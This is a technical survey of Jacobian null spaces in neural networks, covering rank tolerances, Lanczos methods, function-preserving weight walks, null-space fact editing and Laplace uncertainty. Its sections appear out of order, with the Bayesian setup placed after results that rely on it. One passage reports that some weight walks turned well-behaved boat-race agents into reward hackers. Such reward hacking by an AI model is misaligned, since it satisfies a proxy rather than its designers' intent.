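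Known symmetries provide a check on the tolerance, since rescaling this network's 90 hidden neurons should give at least 90 zero singular values. On Gaussian noise, the computed nullity was usually exactly 90, so the tolerance separated the rescaling directions from all the others. There is no such theoretical value for the ranks on digit images, and some of their decline during training could come from singular values that fell below the tolerance without reaching zero. In exact arithmetic, the rank almost never changes unless the activation pattern does, but a singular value can cross the tolerance at any time.

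### Decomposing JJᵀ or JᵀJ instead

The nonzero eigenvalues of JJᵀ and JᵀJ are the squares of the nonzero singular values of J, so we can decompose whichever matrix is smaller. For the MNIST network, JᵀJ takes 2.6 GB and JJᵀ takes 14.4 GB. JᵀJ is a sum of one term per input, so we can add it up batch by batch without storing all of J. With many parameters and few outputs, JJᵀ is the better choice. For the digit classifier with 407,050 parameters and 100 images, JJᵀ has 1,000 rows and takes 4 MB, whereas JᵀJ would need 663 GB.

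Computing the null space from JᵀJ instead of J loses precision. For example, suppose a Jacobian J with two parameters and three outputs has rows (1, 1), (0.0001, 0) and (0, 0.0001). Its singular values are about 1.41 and 0.0001, and single precision can represent both. But the diagonal entries of JᵀJ are 1 + 10⁻⁸, which single precision rounds to 1. All four entries are then 1, so the rounded matrix has a null direction, (1, −1), that J does not have.

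Rounding hides eigenvalues of JᵀJ smaller than about e·σ₁², where e is the machine precision, and therefore singular values of J smaller than about √e·σ₁. In single precision this limit is about 3 × 10⁻⁴·σ₁, compared with 10⁻⁷·σ₁ for a direct decomposition of J. In double precision, the limit when using JᵀJ is about 10⁻⁸·σ₁.

### Products without a stored matrix

Many algorithms never need the entries of JᵀJ, only its product with a given vector v. Automatic differentiation can compute this product in two steps:

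1. A forward pass computes each signal in the network together with its rate of change as the weights move along v. The rates at the outputs form the vector Jv.
2. A backward pass starts from Jv, in the place where the gradient of the loss would normally go, and returns Jᵀ(Jv).

In the two-weight network at (2, 3), with inputs 1 and 2 and v = (1, 0), multiplying v by J gives (3, 6), and multiplying that by Jᵀ gives (45, 30), which is the first column of JᵀJ. For other losses, multiplying by H between these two steps gives JᵀHJv.

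According to Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, each product takes about as much computation as one gradient evaluation and needs memory proportional to p. They use these products to look for flat directions in an image classifier with 22 million parameters, for which storing JᵀJ would take 1.9 million GB.

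Granziol and Juarev use a cruder method for the Hessian of the loss, because it suits models whose weights are spread over many processors. They compute the gradient at θ + εv and θ − εv, subtract, and divide by 2ε. If ε is too large, the curvature changes along the step, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate. They estimate that the typical error at the best ε is about 10⁻⁵ in single precision and 10⁻² in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. For a model with 160 million parameters, the isolated large eigenvalues appeared only when ε was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Outside that range, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Because the error can blur even the largest eigenvalues, this method cannot distinguish a tiny eigenvalue from zero.

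### Why the smallest eigenvalues are the hardest to find

The Lanczos method extracts eigenvalues from such products. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the matrix, removes the components along all earlier vectors, and repeats. After m steps, the matrix restricted to the span of these vectors is a small m × m matrix, which is easy to decompose. Each eigenvalue of the small matrix represents a group of eigenvalues of the full matrix, and has a weight that estimates the fraction of the full matrix's eigenvalues in that group.

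Each multiplication by JᵀJ scales a vector's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue. After ten multiplications, a component with eigenvalue 100 has grown by a factor of 10²⁰ relative to one with eigenvalue 1. The few largest eigenvalues therefore emerge within a few steps. The small ones contribute little to each product and lie too close together, relative to the full range of the spectrum, for the method to separate them.

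*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about λ₁/m², where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. For singular values, the limit is only about σ₁/m. Reaching 10⁻⁷ times σ₁, the limit of single precision, would take about ten million steps.

Rounding causes trouble much earlier. It gradually makes the Lanczos vectors lose their perpendicularity, and eigenvalues already found reappear as duplicates, known as ghosts. *HessFormer* (2025), a software package for computing Hessian spectra of large language models, cannot go beyond ten steps for this reason. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy at around 100 steps. They reached 1,200 by storing every vector and repeatedly making the vectors perpendicular again, which took about 750 GB of memory on 16 processors for a model with 150 million non-embedding parameters.

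Block methods look for several small eigenvalues at once. Huang and colleagues use one called LOBPCG, which keeps k perpendicular directions and adjusts them together to minimize the ratio vᵀJᵀJv/vᵀv, whose minimum is the smallest eigenvalue. For a network with 4,611 parameters, finding 64 directions took 39 seconds, while a full decomposition took 10 seconds and gave the whole spectrum. The block method is useful only when the full matrix is too large to decompose, and then 64 directions would cover very little of the null space. Huang and colleagues compared their image classifier's outputs on 512 images, with 1,000 outputs each, so its null space has more than 21 million dimensions.

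### Projecting onto the null space

Often one needs only the part of a given vector v that lies in the kernel, not a basis. The rest of v lies in the row space of J, the set of all combinations of its rows, and we can subtract it:

1. Compute the output change r = Jv.
2. Solve JJᵀa = r for a.
3. Return v − Jᵀa.

The result is in the kernel because J(v − Jᵀa) = r − JJᵀa = 0. For the two-weight network with input 1, J = (3, 2) and JJᵀ = 13. Starting from v = (1, 0), we get r = 3 and a = 3/13, and the projection is (4/13, −6/13), a multiple of the null vector (2, −3).

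The second step does not require forming JJᵀ, because the conjugate gradient method solves such equations using only matrix-vector products. Near-null directions slow this method for the same reason they slow Lanczos. If it stops early, the projected vector keeps some of its components along directions with small singular values, so the projection treats these directions as partly null. Another approach, described later with Bayesian uncertainty, alternates between projections for small batches of inputs.

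Huang and colleagues build this partial treatment into their method by solving (I + JᵀJ/α)d = v, where I is the identity matrix and α is a positive number they choose. The solution d keeps a fraction α/(λ + α) of the component of v along each eigenvector of JᵀJ, where λ is the eigenvalue. Components along null directions are unchanged, those with λ much larger than α almost disappear, and those in between shrink.

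### Near-null directions and the choice of cutoff

If the singular values fell into a group of large ones and a group close to zero, any tolerance between the groups would give the same nullity. Belrose and Scherlis did find a sharp drop of this kind in their small network before training. Other networks have no gap. To see what happens then, suppose a Jacobian with eight parameters has the singular values

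10, 3, 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.

The exact nullity is 1. With a cutoff of 0.05, the last three values count as zero and the nullity is 3. With a cutoff of 0.5, it is 5. Each nonzero value is about a third of the one before, so the spectrum has no gap that would justify choosing one cutoff over the other.

Huang and colleagues measured a similar spectrum in the network with 4,611 parameters. This recurrent network, which feeds the state of its 64 tanh neurons back in at each time step, had learned to remember three binary signals. The eigenvalues of JᵀJ fell smoothly over nine orders of magnitude.

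| Cutoff, as a fraction of the largest eigenvalue | Directions below the cutoff | Share of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,701 | 37% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3,684 | 80% |
| 10⁻³ | 4,418 | 96% |
| 10⁻² | 4,565 | 99% |

Very few of these directions have to be exact invariances. Each neuron in this architecture has two biases that enter only through their sum, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the network's output. This gives 64 exact null directions. The tanh neurons have no rescaling symmetry that would add more, and the other directions in the table may all be only near-null.

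A cutoff is easier to justify if it corresponds to a tolerable change in the outputs. A short step of length s along a direction with singular value σ changes the outputs by about sσ, so the cutoff is the largest tolerable change divided by s. The effective null fraction, described in the next section, uses this principle.

### A soft count of effective parameters

Instead of counting each direction as zero or one, we can let it count in part. For the eigenvalues λᵢ of JᵀJ and a positive number α, define

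N(α) = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α).

A direction counts almost fully if λᵢ is much larger than α, half if the two are equal, and hardly at all if λᵢ is much smaller. The table applies this to the made-up spectrum, with α equal to the square of each cutoff.

| Singular value | λ | Contribution for α = 0.25 | Contribution for α = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.998 |
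| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.265 | 0.973 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.038 | 0.800 |
| 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.004 | 0.265 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000 | 0.038 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **N(α)** | | **3.08** | **5.07** |

The corresponding hard counts are 3 and 5. The soft count has the advantage of changing gradually. Raising the cutoff from 0.29 to 0.31 lowers the hard count from 4 to 3, but the soft count only from 3.55 to 3.49. The choice of α still matters as much as the cutoff did. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this kind of count the effective dimension and notes that it grows as a power of 1/α when the eigenvalues follow a power law.

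The soft projection keeps a fraction α/(λᵢ + α) of each direction, and these fractions add up to p − N(α). We can therefore estimate N(α) without finding any eigenvalues by averaging vᵀd over many vectors v of random signs, where d is the soft projection of v, and subtracting the average from p. For a quadratic loss, twice the sampling estimate λ̂ of the learning coefficient is also a soft count, computed from the loss's curvatures with α = γ/(nβ).

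### How the choice of coordinates affects the count

The nullity stays the same when the weights θ are replaced by new coordinates ψ through a smooth invertible map with a smooth inverse. Let A be the matrix of derivatives of ψ with respect to θ. By the chain rule, the new Jacobian is JA⁻¹. Since (JA⁻¹)(Av) = Jv, v is in the old kernel exactly when Av is in the new one. Because A is invertible, it maps the old kernel one-to-one onto the new one, so the two have the same dimension.

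The singular values do change. JᵀJ becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀJᵀJA⁻¹, the rule Kristiadi and colleagues give for metrics and for Hessians at a minimum. Suppose each direction in the made-up spectrum is a single weight, and replace the weight w whose singular value is 0.03 with ψ = w/100. A unit change in ψ is a change of 100 in w, so the singular value becomes 3. With a cutoff of 0.5, the nullity falls from 5 to 4, and the soft count for α = 0.25 rises from 3.08 to 4.05. A singular value of 0 stays 0 in any units.

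Rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network can also change the number of directions counted as null, without any change of coordinates. The two-weight networks (2, 3) and (6, 1) compute the same function, but on the input 1 the first has a nonzero eigenvalue of 13 and the second has one of 37. With a cutoff of 20, the first would have two null directions and the second would have one.

Measuring length with the pullback metric JᵀJ removes this dependence but leaves only the exact nullity to count, because every direction outside the kernel then changes the outputs by one unit per unit of length. Bai, Rosenberg and Xu (2022), in *A Geometric Understanding of Natural Gradient*, use this metric to define flatness in a way that does not depend on coordinates, assuming that J has no kernel. A near-null count needs a measure of length from another source, such as the optimizer or a prior belief about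 the size of the weights.

### Measured spectra in larger networks

Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, computed the tangent kernel JJᵀ of three image classifiers on 1,000 images, before and after training. They fitted the density of eigenvalues x near zero with an inverse gamma law, proportional to xᵃe^(−b/x) for constants a and b. As x approaches zero, this density falls faster than any power of x, so the fit implies very few eigenvalues close to zero. The null space in the weights can still be very large, because its dimension is p − nk even when JJᵀ has no zero eigenvalues.

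Language models have so many outputs that a full tangent kernel can be computed only for a small selection of them. *Spectral Reach* (2026) decomposed the tangent kernel of a model with 3.8 million parameters, using 40 vocabulary entries at each of 256 positions in one short text. This gives at most 10,240 nonzero eigenvalues, so more than 99.7% of weight space is null by construction.

Lanczos calculations can use far more text, but those on the largest models have run for very few steps. *HessFormer* analysed a model with 70 billion parameters, and Granziol and Juarev analysed one with about 120 billion, both using about ten steps. By the rule of thumb, ten steps resolve eigenvalues down to a hundredth of the largest, so these spectra contain almost no information about how many directions are null.

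Meterez and colleagues took 1,200 steps, which reach much further. They computed the Gauss-Newton matrix of their language model on 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The model has an output for each of 8,192 possible next tokens, which gives about 82 billion outputs on this text. It has only 168 million parameters, including the embeddings, so any null directions are not due to having fewer outputs than parameters.

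In the models trained with small and medium batches, the first 8,000 or so eigenvalues, about one per vocabulary entry, stood apart from the rest. The long tail after them followed a power law, with the i-th eigenvalue roughly proportional to i^(−0.96), and had no gap over the range that could be resolved. Between the 100,000th and the 10 millionth eigenvalue, this power law falls by a factor of only about 80. A cutoff at the 100,000th eigenvalue would count 99.9% of directions as near-null, while a cutoff at the 10 millionth would count 94%.

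They also computed the spectrum in the coordinates of the Adam optimizer, which rescales each weight according to the typical size of its gradients. With the largest batches, this removed the distinct group of leading eigenvalues. The tail kept the same exponent and shifted only by a constant factor. The original choice of units therefore doesn't explain the absence of a gap, although the number of directions below any given cutoff still depends on the units.

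Even this calculation cannot determine how many eigenvalues are exactly zero, because it cannot resolve eigenvalues more than about 1.4 million times smaller than the largest. The model has 12 layers with 16 attention heads of size 64. If the heads have the usual value and output matrices, changing these matrices while keeping their product fixed alone gives 12 × 16 × 64² = 786,432 exact null directions, about 0.5% of the parameters. The method cannot distinguish these from directions that are only nearly null.

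## How far can weights move along null directions, and what changes when they do?

A null space computed at one set of weights is a reliable guide only near those weights, because the kernel of J turns as the weights change. In the two-weight network f(x) = w₁·ReLU(w₂x), the null direction at (2, 3) is (2, −3). Following it in a straight line for a distance of 3.6 leads to (4, 0), where the output is zero. To go that far without changing the function, we can take shorter steps and correct the weights after each one:

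1. Move a distance of 0.36 along the null direction, to (2.2, 2.7). The product of the weights falls from 6 to 5.94.
2. Take a gradient step on the squared difference from the original output. With a suitable step size, this leads to (2.213, 2.711) and brings the product back to 6.00.
3. Compute the null direction again. It is now (2.213, −2.711), which is 5.5° away from the old one.

After ten rounds, the weights are (5.01, 1.20) and the output is still 6.00x. The null direction has turned by 43° in total.

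### Hessian Null Space Continuation

Huang and colleagues apply the same cycle to networks with up to 86 million parameters. Their method, Hessian Null Space Continuation (HNC), starts from a trained network θ₀ and a fixed collection of inputs, the probe set. It measures the change in outputs with the loss

L(θ) = ½ · average of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖² over the probe set,

which is half the behavioural loss of Bushnaq and colleagues. Each round then has four parts:

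1. **Null space.** Find directions in which JᵀJ has an eigenvalue below a chosen fraction of the largest one. The fraction ranges from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, depending on the experiment.
2. **Step.** Move a short distance in one of these directions.
3. **Restoration.** Take several gradient descent steps on L to bring the outputs back towards those of θ₀.
4. **Check.** If the loss is above a ceiling, undo the move, shorten the step and recompute the null space. Otherwise keep the new weights, and recompute the null space at regular intervals anyway.

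The direction in the second part can be random or chosen to increase some quantity. To steer the walk, Huang and colleagues compute the gradient of that quantity with respect to the weights and apply the soft projection described in the previous section. A steered walk repeats the projection at every step, so it always uses the current J.

The researchers tested each part of the method on the small recurrent network with 4,611 parameters. Without the projection, a steered walk ruined the network within a few dozen steps, even with restoration running. Recomputing the null space more often always kept the loss lower, and it was essential with large steps. Taking smaller steps worked better than correcting large ones through restoration. With a large step size, twelve restoration steps per round only reduced the final task loss from 6.6 to 3.6 times its original value.

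They also compared HNC with ordinary training on the task plus a penalty for resembling the original network. The penalized runs left the low-loss region within 20 steps and returned later. At any given loss, HNC reached networks that differed more from the original.

### Memory without fixed points

The recurrent network has three input channels and must output the last nonzero signal, +1 or −1, that arrived on each. After ordinary training, it stores each of the 2³ = 8 possible combinations as a stable fixed point, a pattern of activity in its 64 neurons that stays the same until new input arrives. The eight fixed points form the corners of a cube.

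Huang and colleagues ran HNC from five such networks. In random walks, the eight fixed points disappeared, but the networks still solved the task with over 99.9% accuracy. In one of these networks, activity kept drifting between inputs but stayed within eight separate regions. Most of the drift was in directions that the output weights map to zero, so the outputs stayed steady. Steered walks produced other arrangements, with different numbers of fixed points.

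These networks are equally accurate, but their outputs are not identical. Training had stopped at a loss below 0.00005, whereas networks were accepted during the random walks if their loss was below 0.01, a threshold 200 times higher. In addition, 96% of directions counted as null in these walks, although only 64 directions are guaranteed to be exact invariances. The experiment therefore shows that a connected region of good solutions contains very different mechanisms, but it does not show that these mechanisms lie in the same fibre.

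The differences appeared on unusual inputs. One steered network lost its memories during long gaps between signals, and the network reached at random failed when signals were stronger than in training.

HNC can also simplify a network. Huang and colleagues steered a walk to shrink the outgoing weights of as many neurons as possible. They could then delete 53 of the 64 neurons and keep 100% accuracy, whereas the original network began making errors at the first deletion they tested.

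### A vision transformer with different internal representations

A larger experiment used a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The probe set was 512 photographs from a different collection, Places-365. Huang and colleagues steered the walk to reduce the highest centered kernel alignment (CKA) between any layer of the new network and any layer of the original. CKA is a score from 0 to 1 that measures how closely two layers agree on which images are similar.

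By the end, the weights had changed by only 1.3% in norm, and ImageNet top-1 accuracy had fallen by less than one percentage point. Yet the internal representations were less similar to the original model's than those of any other trained model in the comparison, or even an untrained transformer. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because HNC was minimizing this similarity score and the other models were not. But a second similarity measure, based on each image's nearest neighbours, also fell, even though HNC was not minimizing it.

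A likely explanation for the change is that hidden layers can change a lot in ways that don't affect later layers, as in the drifting memory network. General damage to the network cannot explain it, because random noise that reduced accuracy by the same amount left the CKA score above 0.98.

A walk can also make two networks more alike. Huang and colleagues steered the transformer towards a larger one and raised the average similarity between corresponding layers from 0.78 to 0.96, while the steered transformer kept 96% of its predictions on the probe images.

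In another experiment, they changed how well a network's features predict recordings from macaque visual cortex, a score researchers use to rank networks as models of the brain. For one vision transformer with 86 million parameters, the score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, a wider range than they found across seven architectures. On images and recording sites not used in the steering, the range was only 0.039. So some of what researchers attribute to a model's architecture or training data may depend on which of many similar solutions training happened to reach.

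Moving the transformer's weights along many of the directions that are null on the probe set could in principle change its outputs on other images, as in Kim's modular addition network. The drop in accuracy was small in this experiment, but the method doesn't guarantee that.

Huang and colleagues found that the original and final networks mostly succeeded and failed on the same new images, with a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.8. This was at least as high as the agreement between the original and a copy that repeated the last stage of training with a different random seed. The original and final networks chose the same class less often on drawings and sketches than on ordinary photographs. Larger probe sets preserved accuracy better, but running time grew in proportion to their size.

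### Holding a score fixed instead of the outputs

HNC can preserve quantities other than the outputs, but preserving a less detailed quantity gives much weaker protection. Huang and colleagues repeated the transformer experiment with 512 labelled ImageNet photographs, testing three choices of what to hold fixed. The last column compares the walks at the same change in internal representation, a drop of 0.6 in CKA.

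| Quantity held fixed | Number of constraints | Probe images with the same prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 class scores for each image | 512,000 | 99.3% |
| The loss on each image | 512 | 87.5% |
| The average loss | 1 | 79.3% |

With only the average loss fixed, the network can make new errors on some images if it improves on others.

Using the training loss directly causes another problem. Training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, so a step along a direction without curvature can still raise the loss at first order. On the memory task, 300 steps in the worst such direction raised the task loss about tenfold, while the corresponding walk with fixed outputs kept the loss within 10% of its starting value.

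The reinforcement learning experiments also hold a score fixed. One of them uses a boat race on a small grid, where an agent should travel clockwise around a track. A proxy reward gives 3 points whenever the agent enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and subtracts 1 point for each move. By stepping on and off the same tile, the agent can reward hack, which means collecting reward without doing what the designer intended.

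Huang and colleagues trained ten agents on their true progress around the track, and all ten learned to circle it. They then ran HNC from each agent, keeping an estimate of the proxy reward fixed while changing the agent's action choices as much as possible. Three of the ten walks ended in reward hacking, with no net progress around the track.

The walk was designed to change these three agents' action probabilities, which are their outputs, so the agents did not move through the null space of J. Fixing a single number, such as the expected reward, removes at most one dimension from the available first-order changes, so behaviour can still vary a great deal. The result shows that the proxy reward permits reward hacking close to a well-behaved agent in weight space, but not that changes which preserve an agent's outputs can make it misbehave.

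Moving weights along null directions can also improve performance. In a simulated search for the source of an odour, HNC found an agent that followed the edge of the odour plume instead of flying straight into it. The new agent succeeded in some of the trials with sparse odour or noisy wind, all of which the original agent had failed.

### Width, number of classes and the effective null fraction

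Huang and colleagues trained 75 convolutional image classifiers, with five widths and between 7 and 100 classes, to see how a network's size and task affect how freely its weights can move without changing its outputs. They measured the effective null fraction, the share of directions in which a small step leaves the outputs nearly unchanged. The step's length s is 1% of the norm of the weights, and "nearly unchanged" means that the output-matching loss rises by at most 0.05. A step along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λs², so a direction counts as null if λ is at most 0.1/s².

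The effective null fraction rose with network width and fell with the number of classes at every tolerance tested. It stayed large even for the narrowest networks on the hardest task.

Counting outputs explains at least part of this pattern. The probe set had 512 images, so J had 512 rows per class, and any parameters in excess of that number add exact null directions. From the networks' parameter counts, we can work out the smallest possible null fraction:

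| Width | 7 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.3% | 37.4% |
| 96 | 99.9% | 98.1% |

These minimum values rise with width and fall with the number of classes, so the trends would appear even if the networks had no redundancy as functions.

The curvature per output along the directions that HNC followed is less directly tied to these counts. It tended to be higher for tasks with more classes and lower for wider networks. Harder tasks may therefore leave directions that are less flat as well as fewer. But the cutoff in this experiment was a fixed fraction of the largest eigenvalue, so HNC could follow more strongly curved directions in networks where that eigenvalue was larger.

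### Earlier function-preserving paths

HNC builds on the older idea of using JᵀJ to find long paths that change the outputs as little as possible. Raghavan, Li and Thomson (2020), in *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks*, first showed how much the choice of direction matters. They took an image classifier with 91% accuracy and changed its weights by a vector of length 1. Random directions left the accuracy between 88% and 91%. A direction chosen from the eigenvectors of JᵀJ with large eigenvalues reduced it to 13%.

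They then looked for ways to remove parts of a network without losing accuracy. If u points from the current weights towards a network without those parts, each step v minimizes

vᵀJᵀJv − β·vᵀu, with ‖v‖² at most 0.01.

The first term penalizes changes to the outputs, the second rewards progress, and β balances them. Setting the derivative to zero gives a step proportional to (JᵀJ + μI)⁻¹u, where μ enforces the limit on the step's length. This is the same soft projection that HNC uses for steering, applied to a different target. Along one path, Raghavan and colleagues removed 30 convolutional filters and 1,000 other neurons while every network on the path stayed above 87% accuracy. Moving the same weights to zero along a straight line caused a sharp collapse in accuracy.

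Raghavan and Thomson (2020), in *Sparsifying networks by traversing Geodesics*, used the method to set 70% of the weights in a digit classifier to zero, which left it with 96.8% accuracy. They also tried it on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill when it learns a new one. One network's accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 99% to 10% after it was trained on pictures of clothing. They trained a separate network on the clothing and followed a path towards it from the digit network, using JᵀJ computed on the digits. Some networks along the path reached about 80% on both tasks, which is far better than 10% on the digits but still well below the original 99%.

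A stricter approach to continual learning (learning tasks one after another) would project every update for the new task onto the kernel of J on the old task's inputs. Each additional task adds rows to J, so the room for new learning can only shrink. The kernel also changes as the weights move, so a projection computed at the end of the old task gradually stops preserving the network's outputs on the old inputs. Keeping the projection up to date requires access to those inputs.

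### The null space of a layer's activations

Many methods for protecting old behaviour avoid the second problem by using a different null space. It consists of the free directions that Bushnaq and colleagues describe for layers whose activations satisfy linear relations. Take a linear layer with weight matrix W, and let the columns of K₀ be the activations that enter this layer on the inputs we want to protect. Choose a weight change Δ with ΔK₀ = 0. Then for every number t,

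(W + tΔ)K₀ = WK₀ + tΔK₀ = WK₀.

The equation is exact because the layer's output is linear in its weights. If no other weights change, the later layers receive the same signals, so the network's outputs on the protected inputs stay the same for a step of any size.

The guarantee also covers changes to several layers at once. The first changed layer produces the same outputs as before, so the next changed layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on through the network. In a language model, K₀ must include the activations at every position in the protected text, because later attention heads can read from any of them.

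For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂) and we want to keep its output on the input (1, 2) unchanged. Adding t(2, −1) to the weights (a₁, a₂) changes the sum by 2t − 2t = 0, however large t is.

Every change of this kind is also in the kernel of J, since outputs that stay constant for all t have a derivative of zero at t = 0. The converse is false. In the two-weight network on the input 1, the hidden layer receives the activation 1 and the output layer receives 3. Neither is zero, so only the zero change satisfies ΔK₀ = 0 in both layers. But J has the null direction (2, −3), in which the effects of changing the two layers cancel.

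The activation null space also excludes weight changes that alter a layer's output but not the network's output. If a layer has m inputs and d outputs, and the protected activations span r dimensions, the allowed changes form a space of dimension d(m − r), which is zero when r = m. Although this leaves fewer directions, the guarantee is exact for any step size, and we only need to decompose an m × m matrix instead of computing J.

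### Editing facts in language models

This guarantee attracted researchers who edit individual facts in a language model without retraining the model. Their methods usually treat a weight matrix W in the middle layers as a lookup table. The activation at the name of a subject, such as "France", is the key k, and the layer's output Wk is the value that carries the stored fact. An edit changes W so that the key produces a new value.

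*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a projection that confines each edit to the null space of K₀, a matrix whose columns are the keys of the facts to preserve. K₀ can be very large, so the editor works with K₀K₀ᵀ instead, which allows the same changes, as *EvoEdit* (2025) notes. The edit has the form ΔP, where P projects onto the null space. Since PK₀ = 0, the edit leaves every preserved value unchanged.

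The projection can also block the edit. For a new fact with key k*, the output changes by ΔPk*, which is zero if k* is a linear combination of the preserved keys. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes a milder form, in which k* partly overlaps with the preserved keys and the edit becomes weaker.

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that K₀K₀ᵀ usually has full rank in practice, so the only change that satisfies the condition exactly is zero. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues below a threshold, such as 0.02, as zero. As a result, each edit slightly disturbs the preserved values. Over 2,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model, this disturbance grew and often exceeded that of MEMIT, an older method that penalizes changes to preserved facts but does not project.

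Liu and colleagues then made up to 10,000 edits, one at a time. The table shows the percentage of edits for which the model's most likely answer was the new fact.

| Model | Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 |
| | MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 |
| | BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 |
| GPT-J 6B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
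| | MEMIT | 97.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| | BetaEdit | 98.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 |

A score of zero here means the edits ruined the model, not just that it forgot some facts. MEMIT outlasted AlphaEdit on LLaMA 3, so the projection alone does not explain which methods survive.

BetaEdit keeps the projection but adds two safeguards. It penalizes the remaining disturbance to the preserved values, and it recomputes P every 1,000 edits so that the protected keys include those of earlier edits. On LLaMA 3, removing either safeguard reduced the score to zero by 5,000 edits. BetaEdit and HNC both depend on updating the null space, BetaEdit because the set of protected keys grows and HNC because the kernel itself rotates.

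BetaEdit also relies on each edit having its own subject. When Liu and colleagues attached edits to the last word of the prompt, which many prompts share, the score on LLaMA 3 fell from 54.7% after 300 edits to zero after 2,000.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, found a similar limit when they applied edits in batches of 100. They counted an edit as successful if the model preferred the new answer to the old one. Across four models, AlphaEdit's success rate was 97% to 99.8% after 2,000 edits but only 48% to 49% after 5,000, about the same as choosing between the two answers at random. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J had recovered to 98% and LLaMA 3 8B to 69%, while the other two had not recovered. They could not tell whether GPT-J's recovery was real or an artefact of the evaluation.

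Even 2,000 edits had side effects on LLaMA 3 8B, where the score for preserving related facts fell from 89% to 69%. The guarantee covers only facts whose keys are in K₀ or are combinations of those keys, and K₀ comes from a sample of text.

AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, after only 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma's extra normalization step, which rescales the layer's output, violates the assumptions behind the projection. The rescaling could explain why the model fails to learn new facts, because it alters the value the edit was meant to produce. But it cannot explain damage to facts that the projection protects exactly, because if ΔK₀ = 0, the normalization step receives the same input as before the edit and gives the same result.

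*CrispEdit* (2026) measures a model's general abilities with a loss and projects edits onto the approximate null space of that loss's Hessian. This can allow changes that the activation method rules out, such as changes in different layers that compensate for each other. But as with HNC, the protection holds only near the original weights, and moving along a direction in which the loss is flat can still change individual outputs.

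Σ = (JᵀHJ + αI)⁻¹.

For outputs with independent Gaussian noise of variance τ², H is the identity divided by τ². The variance along an eigenvector of JᵀHJ with eigenvalue λ is 1/(λ + α). In the kernel λ = 0, so the variance is 1/α, which Roy and colleagues point out comes entirely from the prior. More data can shrink the variance in other directions, but the variance in a null direction stays at 1/α until a new input removes that direction from the kernel.

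The kernel part of a random sample has a mean squared length equal to the nullity divided by α, so it can be very long. Under the prior, the whole weight vector has a mean squared length of p/α. If most directions are null, a sample therefore lies about as far from the trained weights as a typical draw from the prior lies from zero.

### Why a cruder model gives better predictions

Sampled Laplace, the most direct way to use this Gaussian, draws weights from it, runs the network with each draw and averages the predictions. It works badly. For a digit classifier with 44,000 parameters, Roy and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 15.7%. Linearized Laplace uses the same Gaussian but replaces the network with its first-order approximation, f(θ̂) + J(θ − θ̂). Adding this second approximation raised the accuracy to 93.0%, recovering most of the accuracy lost to the Gaussian approximation.

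To explain this, the researchers write each sample as the sum of θ̂, a component in the kernel of J and a component perpendicular to the kernel. The kernel component doesn't change the linearized network's outputs on the training inputs, since J maps it to zero. It leaves the real network's outputs there nearly unchanged only while the step is short, because the fibre curves away from the straight line.

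The network f(x) = w₁·ReLU(w₂x) shows how large the error can be. Suppose the trained weights are (2, 3), with one training input x = 1 and noise of variance 1. (This calculation ignores the prior's pull towards weights of equal size.) The variance is 1/(13 + α) along (3, 2) and 1/α along the null direction (2, −3). A step of length s in the null direction changes the network's actual output from 6 to 6(1 − s²/13), as long as w₂ stays positive. The table shows the effect of a step of one standard deviation.

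| α | Length of step | Linearized output | Real output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 6 | 5.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 5.54 |
| 0.1 | 3.16 | 6 | 1.38 |

Observing the same input 100 times would raise the eigenvalue from 13 to 1,300 and leave the last column unchanged. The result also depends on which of several equivalent networks training found. At (6, 1), which computes the same function, the step for α = 0.1 gives 4.38 instead of 1.38.

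### Testing the explanation

Roy and colleagues separated the two components in a small network fitted to a sine curve. When they ran the real network with weights sampled from the kernel component alone, its predictions varied widely at the training points.

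## Why do redundant directions distort Bayesian estimates of uncertainty?

A trained network gives one prediction for each input, even when its training data contained little information about that input. Bayesian methods estimate how much to trust that prediction by considering many weight settings that fit the data and measuring how much their outputs vary. A sampler can look for such settings along null directions, but if it steps too far, it reaches settings that do not fit the data.

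### The Laplace approximation

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability density over the weights before any data arrive. The usual choice is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/α for every weight. To get the posterior, we multiply the prior by the probability that each network assigns to the training targets, then normalize. The posterior's peak θ̂ is the most probable parameter vector. Training with weight decay searches for this peak, because weight decay corresponds to the Gaussian prior.

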